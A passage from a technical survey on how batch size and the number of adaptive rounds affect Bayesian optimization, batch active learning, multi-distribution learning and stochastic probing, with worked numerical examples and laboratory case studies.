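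Takeno and Iwazaki turn the factor into a separate, one-off term. They count the experiments at settings where the variance, judged from finished results alone, is at least σ²/Q. There can be at most $6Q\gamma_T + Q$ of these. Everywhere else the pending results matter little, since even Q repeats of the same measurement could do no more than halve the variance. For the squared exponential kernel, the regret is then of order

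$$Q\ln^{d+1}Q + \sqrt{T\ln^{2d+3}T}.$$

The first term doesn't grow with T, so it becomes negligible in a long campaign. The method needs no initial round of uncertainty sampling, which Takeno and Iwazaki consider often ineffective in practice. They say the same of methods that discard settings in phases, although those methods still have better theoretical bounds. In their simulations with three inputs and up to 32 pending results, regret depended only mildly on Q, particularly for Q up to four.

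Exact measurements give much lower regret bounds than noisy ones, but the bounds for the final choice show no gain from running experiments in parallel. The best bounds Takeno and Iwazaki could expect from their approach improve no faster than those from running only T/Q experiments one at a time. It is an open question whether a better analysis can show a speed-up.

Asynchronous methods are still uncommon in physical laboratories. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* describes them as only beginning to appear in materials research.

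### Wrong models and many inputs

All these bounds assume that the experimenter knows a suitable kernel. In practice she often estimates the length-scale from her data, which makes the predicted uncertainty depend on the results. If the chemist's yields vary over 3 degrees instead of 10, her model understates the uncertainty at temperatures between the ones she measured. In a wide batch, she runs many poorly spaced reactions before any result can correct the mistake. Batch pure exploration can also lose the best setting for good, because once a wrong confidence interval rules it out, no later batch will test it again.

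Batch methods can also outperform sequential ones on real data, contrary to expectation. Desautels and colleagues tested their method on recordings of leg-muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, where the task was to find the best of 116 pairs of stimulating electrodes. With 200 measurements, the sequential method found the best pair in 18 of 100 runs, while methods using batches of ten found it in about 40. The function being optimized had many separate peaks, and the sequential method often settled on the wrong one. The batch methods had to choose ten experiments before seeing any results, which forced them to explore more widely at the start.

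The amount of exploration can matter more than the number of rounds. In one of Li and Scarlett's tests, a standard formula widened the confidence intervals after each update. The sequential method updates most often, so it explored far too much and had much higher regret.

The guarantees also weaken as the number of inputs, d, grows. For the squared exponential kernel, $\gamma_T$ grows roughly as $(\ln T)^d$, and the bound on average regret is useful only when this is well below T. With 1,000 experiments, $(\ln T)^d$ is about 330 for three inputs but already about 2,300 for four. With ten inputs, T would have to exceed $3 \times 10^{15}$. These figures ignore constants, but constants of ordinary size would not make the bound useful for ten inputs. Takeno and Iwazaki's bound for noisy Matérn functions with ν = 5/2 also guarantees nothing for five or more inputs, because it grows at least as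 fast as T.

A large number of inputs does less harm when the function has a simple form. For a linear kernel, $\gamma_T$ grows only in proportion to d log T. Desautels and colleagues used such a kernel on vaccine data that described each peptide by 45 chemical features. Batches of ten eventually matched the sequential method.

### Batch width in simulated and physical campaigns

To measure how much using fewer rounds worsens results, a comparison must hold the total number of experiments fixed. *TRACE* (2026) does this in simulated molecular design, where the task is to find molecules that score well while changing their central structure. After 20 initial evaluations, the method made 1,000 more in batches of 5, 10, 25 or 40, so the number of rounds ranged from 200 to 25. The final best score showed no clear trend with batch size. However, the test had only five runs per batch size, and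 the uncertainty ranges for different sizes overlapped substantially, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

Fewer updates hurt performance in *Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which studies a method that moves through the search space in small steps. With a budget of 5,000 evaluations, large or growing batches often made better progress per step, but small batches reached lower regret because they allowed many more steps. The growing batch sizes suggested by the theory would have used up the budget in fewer than 30 updates. Large batches are therefore riskier for a method that must move step by step than for one that can search the whole space at once.

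*ChemBOMAS* (2025) makes a looser comparison of batch sizes, from 0.05% to 0.4% of each dataset, on recorded chemical reactions. Larger batches improved the best result only slightly and took much more computing time.

In *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025) simulated reactions with models trained on experimental data. They compared five adaptive rounds of 24 reactions with a non-adaptive design that spread the same total number of reactions evenly over the possible conditions. The adaptive plans did better on every dataset, and on most datasets they had nearly reached the best known conditions by the fifth round. Batches of 48 and 96 also ran for five rounds, so they used two and four times as many reactions and don't show the effect of batch size alone.

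The same group then ran physical campaigns with plates of 96 reactions. For a difficult nickel-catalysed reaction with 88,000 possible conditions, their method found one with a yield of 76% and a selectivity of 92%, while two plates designed by chemists found none that worked. In another case, it led to better manufacturing conditions in four weeks, compared with six months for an earlier campaign. Equipment limited their choice of batch, because the platform had only four heating wells and they allowed just two temperatures per plate. In simulations, the method still found conditions close to the best known under the two-temperature limit.

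Protein engineers have also used a few large rounds. In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) changed five positions in an enzyme, which allows 3.2 million variants. They tested 216 random variants and then two batches of 90 chosen by a model, in total about 0.01% of the possibilities. The yield of the desired product rose from 12% to about 86% after the first model-chosen batch and 93% after the second. Nearly a third of the variants in the first of these batches beat the best random variant. The study tried only one sequence of batch sizes, so it doesn't show whether smaller batches would have reached the same yield with fewer tests.

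Varying the experiments within a batch may matter less than the theory suggests. *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* filled in pending results with a fixed value to make batches more varied, but this had only a limited effect in simulations of 20 protein targets. Most of the method's improvement came from a better starting model, built by adding the output of a protein language model to the few available measurements.

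## Active learning with labels requested in batches

A classifier has to be right almost everywhere, whereas Bayesian optimization only has to find one good setting. In *active learning*, an experimenter has a large pool of unlabelled examples, such as medical scans, and chooses which ones a specialist should label. She wants a classifier whose *error*, the chance of mislabelling a new random example, is at most ε, using as few labels as possible. In *passive learning*, she has a random sample labelled all at once.

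*Active Learning Polynomial Threshold Functions* (Ben-Eliezer, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) treats passive learning as the one-round extreme of active learning. At the other extreme, the experimenter requests one label per round.

### When extra rounds help

The value of extra rounds depends on the *hypothesis class*, the set of classifiers the experimenter considers. If the class contains only thresholds on a line, passive learning takes about 1/ε labels and binary search takes about log(1/ε). If the class contains intervals and the positive examples lie in a tiny one, nearly every label is negative, and each negative label rules out only the intervals that contain that example. The experimenter then needs about 1/ε labels, however many rounds are allowed. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) credits this contrast to Dasgupta and notes that, in the worst case and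 without noise, most classes of interest behave like intervals.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues study classifiers that label a number x by the sign of a polynomial at x. They recover the advantage by letting the experimenter also ask for the signs of the polynomial's derivatives. In medicine, asking for the sign of the first derivative corresponds to asking whether a patient is recovering or getting sicker.

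Suppose the polynomial is quadratic and there are a million examples on the line. A quadratic crosses zero at most twice and turns at most once, so its sign and direction change at most three times in total along the line. If the polynomial has the same sign and direction at two examples, every example between them has the same label too. In the first round, the experimenter asks for the sign and direction at 2,000 random examples, which takes 4,000 queries. Each of the three changes leaves about 1,000 unresolved examples on average, and about 500 more lie beyond each end of the sample. She requests labels for these roughly 4,000 examples in the second round, for a total of about 8,000 queries instead of a million. The same method takes about 1,900 queries in three rounds, while fully adaptive binary search takes about 60.

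For n examples and polynomials of degree m, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that order $m^3 n^{\alpha}/\alpha$ queries are enough in at most $1 + 2/\alpha$ rounds on average. The experimenter can choose α between about 1/log n and 1, and a smaller α means fewer queries but more rounds. If even one of the relevant derivative questions is unavailable, she needs order n queries however many rounds she has. With polynomials in two variables, she still needs order n queries even if she can ask for the signs of all first and second derivatives.

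### Asking only where hypotheses disagree

Another approach uses ordinary labels and works for any class, although it doesn't always save labels. The *CAL* algorithm, named after Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, follows a principle that *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes as never requesting a label that one could already deduce. Hira, Kau and Sorrell (2024), in *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning*, give a version in rounds, for labels without errors:

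1. The experimenter finds the *disagreement region*, the examples on which at least two of the surviving hypotheses give different labels.
2. She requests labels for a random batch of examples from this region.
3. She discards every hypothesis that gets any of these labels wrong.
4. She stops when a random example has a chance of at most ε of falling in the region.

The number of labels depends on the *disagreement coefficient* Θ. If P(r) is the probability that at least two hypotheses with error at most r disagree about a random example, then Θ is the largest value of P(r)/r. For thresholds on evenly spread examples, Θ is 2, because thresholds with error at most r can lie up to r away from the true one on either side.

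Each round can halve the disagreement region. Let Δ be the chance that a random example falls in it. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than 1/(2Θ) of the region survives K labels with probability at most $e^{-K/2\Theta}$. With H hypotheses, R rounds and an allowed risk of failure δ, a batch of

$$K = 2\Theta \ln\frac{HR}{\delta}$$

labels is therefore enough to remove all such hypotheses. The survivors make no errors outside the region, so their overall error is at most Δ/(2Θ). By the definition of Θ, they can then disagree on at most Θ × Δ/(2Θ) = Δ/2 of all examples. After $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds the region has shrunk to ε, and any surviving hypothesis is good enough.

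With a million possible thresholds, ε = 0.001 and δ = 5%, this takes ten rounds of 77 labels, or 770 in all. The usual bound for passive learning, $(1/\varepsilon)\ln(H/\delta)$, is about 16,800 labels.

The experimenter can instead shrink the region by a factor of b in each round, replacing the 2 in the formula for K with b. For the same thresholds, that gives about 2,200 labels in two rounds, 1,080 in three and 730 in five. Five rounds need slightly fewer labels than ten, and adding even a second round eliminates most of the labels that passive learning needs. *Activized Learning* (2011) describes a method that uses just two batches and confines the second to the disagreement region. Whenever more elaborate disagreement-based methods need asymptotically fewer labels than passive learning, this one does too.

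These savings disappear if Θ is too large. Hira and colleagues describe a case with n hypotheses besides the true one, each wrong on a different example of probability 1/n. The disagreement region then contains every example, Θ equals n, and the experimenter has to check them all.

Noisy labels also limit the savings, because one contradiction no longer proves a hypothesis wrong. The *A²* algorithm instead discards a hypothesis only when its error is clearly higher than another's. If the best hypothesis has error ν, Hira and colleagues give the number of halving rounds as order log(1/(Θν)), and one final batch follows these rounds. The number of labels still contains a term of order $\Theta^2\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, so reaching an error very close to ν requires many labels however well the experimenter chooses them.

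### Redundancy within a batch

CAL avoids requesting labels that earlier rounds have made unnecessary, but labels in the same batch can still duplicate one another. When a batch of 77 labels is used to locate a threshold, only the nearest label on each side of the threshold narrows the search. Choosing the most uncertain examples can increase the duplication. If a model's prediction for one scan is uncertain, its predictions for ten nearly identical scans are probably uncertain too, and the batch may include all of them.

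Gentile, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Fast Rates in Pool-Based Batch Active Learning*, balance how informative each example is against how different it is from the rest of the batch. In their basic model, each example is a vector **x** with d features, and the chance of a positive label is $(1 + \langle \mathbf{w}^*, \mathbf{x}\rangle)/2$ for some unknown vector **w\***. The method works in stages:

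1. The pool contains only examples about which the previous stage's model was unsure. The experimenter treats them all as equally informative.
2. She repeatedly picks the example with the largest value of $\sqrt{\mathbf{x}^T \mathbf{A}^{-1}\mathbf{x}}$, where **A** is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\mathbf{z}\mathbf{z}^T$ over the examples **z** already picked in this stage. She stops when this value is small for every remaining example.
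3. She requests all the labels and fits a new model to this stage's labels alone.
4. Where the new model is confident, she accepts its predictions as labels and removes those examples from the pool.
5. She halves the confidence threshold and repeats. At the end she trains a classifier on the accepted predictions.

The formula in the second step measures diversity. In two dimensions, every example of length one starts with a value of 1. After the experimenter picks (1, 0), the value of another copy drops to 0.71, while (0, 1) stays at 1. Like the variance in Bayesian optimization, this measure doesn't depend on the results, so she can plan the whole stage in advance. Her choices approximately maximize the logarithm of the determinant of **A**, which is a *submodular* function (covered in a later section).

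The guarantee depends on how many examples are nearly ambiguous. Gentile and colleagues assume that the chance of a positive label lies within u/2 of one half for at most a fraction $u^{\alpha}$ of examples, when u is small. A larger α means fewer ambiguous examples. For a pool of T examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the method needs

$$N = d^{\alpha/(\alpha+2)}\; T^{2/(\alpha+2)}$$

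labels and about $\log_2(T/d)/(\alpha+2)$ stages. Its error exceeds the lowest possible error by about $N^{-(1+\alpha)/2}$ for fixed d, which is the best possible rate. With a million examples, ten features and α = 2, the formulas give about 3,200 labels and four stages.

If every batch must contain B labels, the experimenter splits long stages into several batches and updates the model only at the end of each stage. With B = 100, a stage of 240 labels becomes batches of 100, 100 and 40. If the last batch must also be full, she requests fewer than B extra labels per stage. B can therefore grow as fast as $T^{2/(\alpha+2)}$, the same power of T as the total number of labels, without changing the rate. She needs to update the model only a logarithmic number of times.

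However, the omitted factors are large. In the example, one of them is $\ln^2(T/\delta)$, which is about 280 for δ = 5%. Multiplying 3,200 by 280 gives nearly 900,000 labels, almost the whole pool, before counting the other constants. So the result shows how batch size can grow with the pool, but a laboratory can't use it to choose between batches of 100 and 1,000.

### One predictor for many data sources

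In *multi-distribution learning*, the experimenter chooses which data source to sample from instead of which example to label. She has k sources, such as hospitals with different patients, and wants one predictor whose error is at most ε on every source. The hypothesis class has *VC dimension* d, which is the size of the largest set of examples that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. Learning one source takes about d/ε labelled samples.

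Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, first assume that some hypothesis in the class makes no errors on any source. One round then takes about dk/ε samples, because any source might be the difficult one. With order log k rounds, about (d + k)/ε samples are enough. For r rounds between these extremes, the number of samples grows as $d\,k^{\Theta(1/r)}/\varepsilon$, where Θ means "of order" and not the disagreement coefficient.

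#### Three levels of difficulty

An example with 10,000 sources shows why each missing round is expensive. Each sample is a string of d bits, and its label says whether an unknown set of positions contains an odd number of 1s. A source produces only certain strings, and its difficulty is the number of independent strings among them. Once the experimenter has that many independent samples, she can work out all the source's other labels by adding up the ones she has. Leaving out constant factors, there are three levels:

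- One hard source needs d samples.
- There are 100 medium sources, which need d/100 samples each.
- The other 9,899 sources are easy and need d/10,000 samples each.

The experimenter doesn't know which source is which, and she learns nothing about one source by sampling another. She also can't recognize the hard source early, because its samples look as independent as a medium source's until she has about d/100 of them.

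| Plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three rounds | d/10,000 from each of 10,000 | d/100 from each of 101 | d from 1 | about 3d |
| Two rounds, skipping the medium level | d/10,000 from each of 10,000 | d from each of 101 | – | about 102d |
| Two rounds, skipping the easy level | d/100 from each of 10,000 | d from 1 | – | about 101d |
| One round | d from each of 10,000 | – | – | 10,000d |

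With three rounds, the experimenter first learns the easy sources, then the medium ones, and finally the hard one. With two rounds she has to skip a level, and either choice requires about 100d samples. Compromising by taking d/1,000 samples from every source in the first round doesn't help, because that would use 10d samples and still leave 101 sources that could be the hard one.

For r rounds, Haghtalab and colleagues use r + 1 levels separated by factors of $k^{1/r}$, so every plan with r rounds has to skip one. This gives a lower bound of order $d\,k^{1/r}/(r\log^2 k)$. With 10,000 sources and two rounds, $k^{1/r}$ is 100, as in the example, but $r\log^2 k$ is about 170, so the general bound becomes informative only for much larger k.

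#### An algorithm for any number of rounds

The algorithm adapts *boosting*, a way to combine several imperfect predictors. It gives every source a weight. In each round, the experimenter fits a predictor to a weighted mixture of the sources and tests it on each source. She then raises the weights of the sources where the predictor did badly and lowers the other weights. The final predictor takes a majority vote of the predictors from all rounds.

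The vote works if every source gets a good predictor in more than half the rounds. Suppose each predictor does badly on sources with a combined weight of at most p. The standard analysis of boosting shows that at most a fraction $(4p)^{r/2}$ of the sources can have bad predictors in half the rounds or more. If p is less than $k^{-2/r}/4$, this fraction is below 1/k, so no such source exists. Making p this small takes order $d\,k^{2/r}/\varepsilon$ samples per round, and testing adds order k/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

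For $k = 10{,}000$ sources, $k^{2/r}$ is 100 with $r = 4$ rounds and 10 with $r = 8$. With two rounds it equals $k$, so the algorithm has no advantage over a single round. A different form of boosting reaches the factor of 100 in three rounds. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of two in the exponent, and the lower bound lacks the factor $1/ε$.

#### When no predictor is perfect

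In the *agnostic* case, there may be no perfect hypothesis, and the experimenter wants one whose highest error on any source is within ε of the lowest possible. The best known number of samples is about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. An earlier method achieves this by adjusting the sources' weights on the order of $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ times and drawing new samples after each adjustment.

Haghtalab and colleagues keep the adjustments but draw new samples only when the weights have changed too much for the existing data to give reliable estimates. The experimenter then collects several times as much data as she immediately needs, so the next few adjustments need no new samples. In the simplest version, a source can trigger a new round only when its highest weight so far has grown by a constant factor. Weights start at 1/k and can't exceed 1, so each source triggers at most order log k rounds, for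 a total of at most order k log k. A more precise rule for what the data can estimate reduces the total to about $\sqrt{k}$ rounds.

For 10,000 sources, that is about 100 rounds regardless of ε, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof uses a bound that contains the eighth power of a logarithm, so at ordinary sizes the simpler bound of order k log k may be smaller.

Nobody has proved that the agnostic case needs close to $\sqrt{k}$ rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues show that any method of the same kind, which only fits predictors to weighted mixtures and measures their errors, needs a number of rounds that grows as a power of k when ε is at most about 1/k. In their hard example, the important sources form a chain, and the experimenter can identify each one only after giving enough weight to the one before it. A method that used the samples differently might avoid this obstacle. In November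 2025 they left open whether a number of rounds polynomial in log(k/ε) would suffice without more samples.

### Batch size with a fixed label budget

In *Beyond Fixed Acquisition Functions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size on recorded genetic screens while keeping the number of measurements fixed. The task was to find *hits*, genes whose alteration has a desired effect on cells, so the score is the number of hits found, not a classifier's accuracy. In a screen for the immune signal IL-2, each method started with 128 random measurements and made 1,920 more. The table gives the average number of hits over five runs.

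| Selection method | 120 rounds of 16 | 60 rounds of 32 | 30 rounds of 64 | 15 rounds of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted chance of a hit | 349 | 348 | 347 | 351 |
| Widest coverage of the candidates (CoreSet) | 301 | 298 | 297 | 297 |
| Uncertainty and diversity combined (BADGE) | 264 | 237 | 217 | 206 |
| Selection rule learned during the screen (TDAL) | 355 | 367 | 354 | 252 |

Random selection found 102 hits. The simplest method found no fewer hits with 15 rounds than with 120, while BADGE found over a fifth fewer. TDAL, which Zhang and colleagues developed, found almost a third fewer with 15 rounds than with 30. It learns how to choose experiments from the results of earlier rounds, so with only 15 rounds it has little to learn from. Redundancy probably matters less here than in training a classifier, because ten similar genes that are all hits count as ten successes.

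The pattern changed in a larger screen of gene pairs, where the number of rounds fell from 400 to 50. CoreSet's hits dropped from 1,827 to 1,378, but BADGE's rose from 921 to 1,016. The method based on the predicted chance of a hit found far more hits than either, and its total fell only from 6,776 to 6,671.

Smaller batches usually produce a somewhat more accurate model for the same number of labels. *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) compared batches of 2, 5 and 10 on a dataset of buildings and found that, in most cases, larger batches needed more labels to reach 80% accuracy. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) tried batches of 5 to 40 when estimating how a treatment's effect varies between people, and the smallest batches tended to give slightly better final results. In *GATTA* (2026), which labels the nodes of networks, larger batches consistently reduced performance.

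Batch size can also change which method is best. TDAL led the IL-2 screen with batches of up to 64 but fell well behind with batches of 128. The *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) found the same effect in a large set of experiments, where methods ranked mostly the same across small batch sizes but quite differently at very large ones. A laboratory that plans to use a few large batches therefore can't rely on comparisons made with small ones.

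## Adaptivity gaps when each trial may fail

In most of the problems above, the experimenter runs a trial to learn something. A trial can also be an attempt to achieve something, such as making a compound or winning a customer. Early results then help because a success makes further attempts at the same goal unnecessary.

*Stochastic probing* is the standard model of this situation. Each trial succeeds independently with a known probability, and the experimenter learns the outcome only by running it. A constraint limits which trials she can run, and the value she gets depends on which ones succeed. *Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Probing* (Gupta, Nagarajan and Singla, 2016) gives the example of a company that can send introductory offers to only K email addresses, some of which are out of use. If two addresses seem to belong to one person and the first works, the company can send the second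 offer to someone else.

The *adaptivity gap* for a given kind of problem is the largest possible ratio of the best adaptive plan's expected value to the best non-adaptive plan's. *Approximating the Stochastic Knapsack Problem* (Dean, Goemans and Vondrák, 2008) proposed it as a measure of how much adaptivity helps. It compares the best plans that exist, even if nobody can compute them.

### A hundred goals and a thousand attempts

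Suppose a laboratory has 100 goals and can make at most 1,000 attempts. Each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability 10%, and a second success at the same goal adds nothing.

If the laboratory must choose all its attempts in advance, it should make ten at each goal, because each attempt at a goal adds less than the one before. All ten attempts at a goal fail with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, so the laboratory reaches about 65 goals.

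If the laboratory sees each result before the next attempt, it can move to a new goal as soon as one succeeds. A thousand attempts would produce 100 successes on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. Successes beyond the hundredth add nothing, and the average shortfall below 100 is $9.5/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or 3.8. The laboratory therefore reaches about 96 goals, 1.48 times as many as under the fixed plan. The fixed plan also produces 100 successes on average, but 35 of them are for goals already reached.

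With K goals, a success chance of p and K/p attempts, the two plans reach these fractions of the goals:

$$\text{fixed: } 1-(1-p)^{1/p}, \qquad \text{adaptive: about } 1-\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{2\pi K}}.$$

As p shrinks, the first fraction tends to 1 − 1/e, or 63%. As K grows, the second tends to 1. The ratio of the second to the first therefore tends to e/(e − 1), about 1.58, and with 10,000 goals and a 1% chance it is 1.57. The adaptive plan's advantage is smaller when the budget is far too small or more than enough. With 500 attempts, the adaptive plan reaches 50 goals and the fixed plan 41, and with 2,000 attempts they reach 100 and 88.

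### Finishing every goal

Now suppose the laboratory needs all 100 goals. The adaptive plan makes ten attempts per goal on average, or 1,000 in total, and in 99% of cases it finishes within about 1,235. A fixed plan with m attempts per goal finishes everything with probability

$$(1-0.9^m)^{100},$$

which first exceeds 99% at m = 88. The fixed plan therefore needs 8,800 attempts.

For K goals and an accepted risk of failure δ, a fixed plan needs about $\ln(K/\delta)/p$ attempts per goal, while an adaptive plan averages 1/p. The ratio grows with the logarithm of K and is about 17.5 for a million goals at 99% confidence.

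Value gaps are often constant because each missed goal reduces the total only by its own share, and a moderate number of attempts at every goal is enough to reach a fixed fraction of them. Completing all the goals depends on the unluckiest one, which takes about 50 attempts on average when there are 100 goals. An adaptive plan makes extra attempts only at the goals that need them, but a fixed plan has to make them at every goal because nobody knows in advance which ones will be unlucky. Even when the gap in value is modest, the gap in the number of attempts can be larger. To reach 96 goals, a fixed plan needs about 3,100 attempts, while an adaptive plan needs 1,000.

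A few rounds recover much of the loss. With two rounds, the laboratory can make 20 attempts at each goal and then 68 at each of the dozen or so that remain.

| Rounds | Goals reached with 1,000 attempts | Average attempts to finish all 100, with at least 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 8,800 |
| 2 | 76 | 2,830 |
| 3 | 81 | 1,940 |
| Fully adaptive | 96 | 1,000 |

Because the goals don't affect one another, the laboratory can follow the fully adaptive plan while making one attempt at every unfinished goal in each round. It then finishes in about 50 rounds on average, compared with 1,000 when it makes one attempt per round, with no extra attempts.

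### Problems with a constant gap

For a broad class of problems, the limit of 1.58 in the example is the worst that can happen. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh (2009), in *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions*, prove that the gap is exactly e/(e − 1) under three conditions:

- The trials are independent.
- The value is monotone, so a further success never lowers it, and submodular, so a success adds no more to a larger collection of successes than to a smaller one.
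- The constraint is a *matroid*, a type of rule that includes "at most 1,000 attempts" and "at most one trial from each group".

A trial's result can also be a number instead of a success or failure, as long as a larger number is never worse. *Discrete Stochastic Submodular Maximization* (2015) points out that this condition is stronger than the usual monotonicity. *Submodular Dominance and Applications* (Qiu and Singla, 2022) extends the upper bound beyond matroids to constraints that allow a suitable random choice of trials in which picking one makes the others less likely to be picked.

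Asadpour and Nazerzadeh also show how to compute a fixed plan that gets almost 63% of the best adaptive value. The adaptive rule that always runs the trial with the largest expected gain guarantees only 50% under a general matroid constraint. An experimenter who can't compute the best adaptive plan may therefore have a better guarantee with a fixed one.

Without monotonicity, extra successes can do harm. Asadpour and Nazerzadeh show that the gap is then unbounded if the experimenter has to keep every success. Gupta and colleagues show that it is at most 40 if she can discard the successes she doesn't want.

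#### Jobs of uncertain length

In the *stochastic knapsack* problem, the experimenter doesn't know in advance how much of the budget each trial will use. Dean and colleagues describe it as scheduling jobs on one machine before a deadline. Each job has a known value and a random duration, and a job still running at the deadline adds no value. They prove that the gap is at most 4 for any distributions of the durations, provided that the durations are independent and the experimenter can't cancel a job once it has started.

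In one of their examples, three jobs are worth 1 each and the deadline is at time 1. Job 1 takes 0.2 or 0.6 with equal probability, job 2 takes 0.8, and job 3 takes 0.4 or 0.9 with equal probability. The best fixed order has an expected value of 1.5. An adaptive scheduler starts with job 1. If it takes 0.2, she runs job 2, which finishes exactly at the deadline. If it takes 0.6, she runs job 3, which finishes in time with probability 1/2. Her expected value is 1.75, so the ratio of adaptive to fixed-order value is 7/6. In another of their three-job examples, the ratio comes close to 5/4, far below the bound of 4.

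A non-adaptive plan here fixes only the order of the jobs, and the machine still runs them one after another. The theorem therefore shows that fixing the order in advance loses little, but it doesn't cover running jobs in parallel. Barak, Berlin and colleagues (2025) study a version in which each job also costs something to run.

#### Constraints on the order of trials

Some constraints depend on the order of the trials, as when a robot can travel only a certain distance or one trial must come before another. These constraints are *prefix-closed*, meaning that an experimenter who can run a sequence of trials can also stop partway through it. Gupta and colleagues proved that under these constraints the gap for monotone submodular value is at most 3. Bradac, Singla and Zuzic proved in *(Near) Optimal Adaptivity Gaps for Stochastic Multi-Value Probing* (2019) that it is exactly 2, even when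 trials have more than two possible results.

The following version of their example shows why it can't be lower. Each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε. The experimenter works on one goal at a time and can't return to a goal she has left. A goal she starts after t total attempts is worth $(1-\varepsilon)^t$.

If she fixes k attempts at the first goal, she succeeds there with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, and everything later is worth $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ times as much as at the start. If N is the value of the best fixed plan, then for the best k

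$$N = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^k + (1-\varepsilon)^k N,$$

so N = 1. An adaptive experimenter leaves each goal immediately after its first success. Her expected value A satisfies

$$A = 1 + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{2-\varepsilon}\,A,$$

where the fraction is the average discount on everything after the first goal. The solution is A = 2 − ε, which is almost twice the fixed value when ε is small.

Bradac and colleagues also consider kidney exchange, where each trial tests whether a transplant is possible and the value is the largest number of transplants that can take place together. This value isn't submodular, but their bounds imply a gap of at most 4.

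### The random-path argument

Proving an upper bound on the gap requires showing that a good fixed plan exists. Gupta and colleagues derive one from the best adaptive plan, which they represent as a tree. Each node is a trial, and its result determines which branch to follow. The experimenter simulates the results with random numbers to pick a path through the tree, then runs all the trials on that path at once. These trials satisfy the constraint because the adaptive plan could have run the same ones.

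The real results usually differ from the simulated ones, so some trials are badly chosen. Bradac and colleagues show that the list still gets at least half the adaptive value on average:

1. They look at the first trial in the tree. It has a simulated result, which determines the next branch, and an independent real result.
2. They give the adaptive plan credit for both results. By submodularity, the two together are worth at most the sum of their separate values, which on average is twice what the fixed plan gets from the trial.
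3. From then on, both plans score only what they add beyond both results. This can't understate the adaptive plan's total, because it has already received the credit. It can only understate the fixed plan's total, because that plan never received the value of the simulated result.
4. Both plans now face the same smaller problem on the same branch, so the argument repeats down the tree. At every trial, the adaptive plan gets at most twice as much as the fixed plan.

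In the 100-goal example, the simulation might assign 3 attempts to one goal and 25 to another, depending on when the simulated successes occur. Such a plan reaches about 51 goals on average, compared with 65 for a plan that gives each goal ten attempts. The argument therefore proves that a good fixed plan exists without finding the best one.

### When successes count only in combination

The gap can be much larger without submodularity. Gupta and colleagues describe a monotone value function for which the gap grows exponentially with the number of trials, even if the only constraint is a limit on how many to run.

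In problems between these extremes, each success has its own value, but a second constraint determines which successes the experimenter can use together. Gupta and colleagues conjectured that with n trials, the gap in these problems grows no faster than a power of log n. Patton, Russo and Singla, in *Submodular Norms with Applications To Online Facility Location and Stochastic Probing* (2023), prove a bound of order log n for a class of values that depend only on the sizes of the results, not on which trials produced them. Rubinstein and Singla, in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (April 2026), credit Li, Lu and Zhang with proving the general conjecture. They also prove that the gap can be as large as order $\log^2 n$, apart from factors of log log n, which nearly matches the upper bound.

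The construction starts from a branching route. Suppose each fork has 100 branches and each branch works with probability 2%. The experimenter can test every branch at the forks along one route, but only successes on a single continuous route count. If she sees the results as she goes, she finds a working branch at 87% of the forks and follows it, whereas if she chooses the route in advance, only 2% of its branches work on average. Testing the side branches hardly helps, because a route that turns off along one of them soon leads to forks she hasn't tested.

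A tree like this has so many branches that the gap would be small relative to n. Rubinstein and Singla therefore reuse trials across the tree, with an error-correcting code ensuring that different routes share few of them. They also join L levels of such trees, with L of order log n/log log n. The first levels contain a few valuable trials, and the later ones contain many low-value trials. An adaptive plan settles the valuable choices first and gets a value of order L, while a fixed plan gets at most order 1/L.

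This result describes growth for extremely large n. The construction needs $L^{2L}$ to be much smaller than $n^{0.1}$, so even L = 2 would take more than a trillion trials.

### Reaching a target in r rounds

*Stochastic submodular cover* generalizes the task of finishing every goal. Each trial has a cost and a random result, and the experimenter wants to raise a monotone submodular function to its maximum value, Q, at the lowest total cost. In the 100-goal example, Q is 100.

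Using a single round can increase the number of trials far more than in that example. Suppose one trial achieves 99 of 100 goals and misses one at random, and each goal also has a trial of its own that always succeeds. An adaptive experimenter needs two trials. She runs the large one, sees which goal it missed, and runs the trial for that goal. If she has to choose all her trials in advance and must be certain of achieving every goal, she needs 100.

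Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, give a method for any number of rounds r. In each round:

1. The experimenter makes a list of trials without running any. She repeatedly adds the trial that is expected to close the largest fraction of the remaining shortfall per unit of cost, averaged over the possible results of the trials already listed. Going from 90 to 95 out of 100 counts as one half.
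2. She runs the trials in that order until the shortfall has fallen by a factor of $Q^{1/r}$.
3. She uses the results to make a new list for what remains.

With Q = 100 and two rounds, the first list reduces the shortfall to below 10 and the second removes it. Ghuge and colleagues prove that reducing the shortfall by a factor of b with one list costs at most order b ln b times as much as the best adaptive plan for the whole task. With $b = Q^{1/r}$, each round costs order $Q^{1/r}(\ln Q)/r$ times as much, so all r rounds together cost order

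$$Q^{1/r}\ln Q$$

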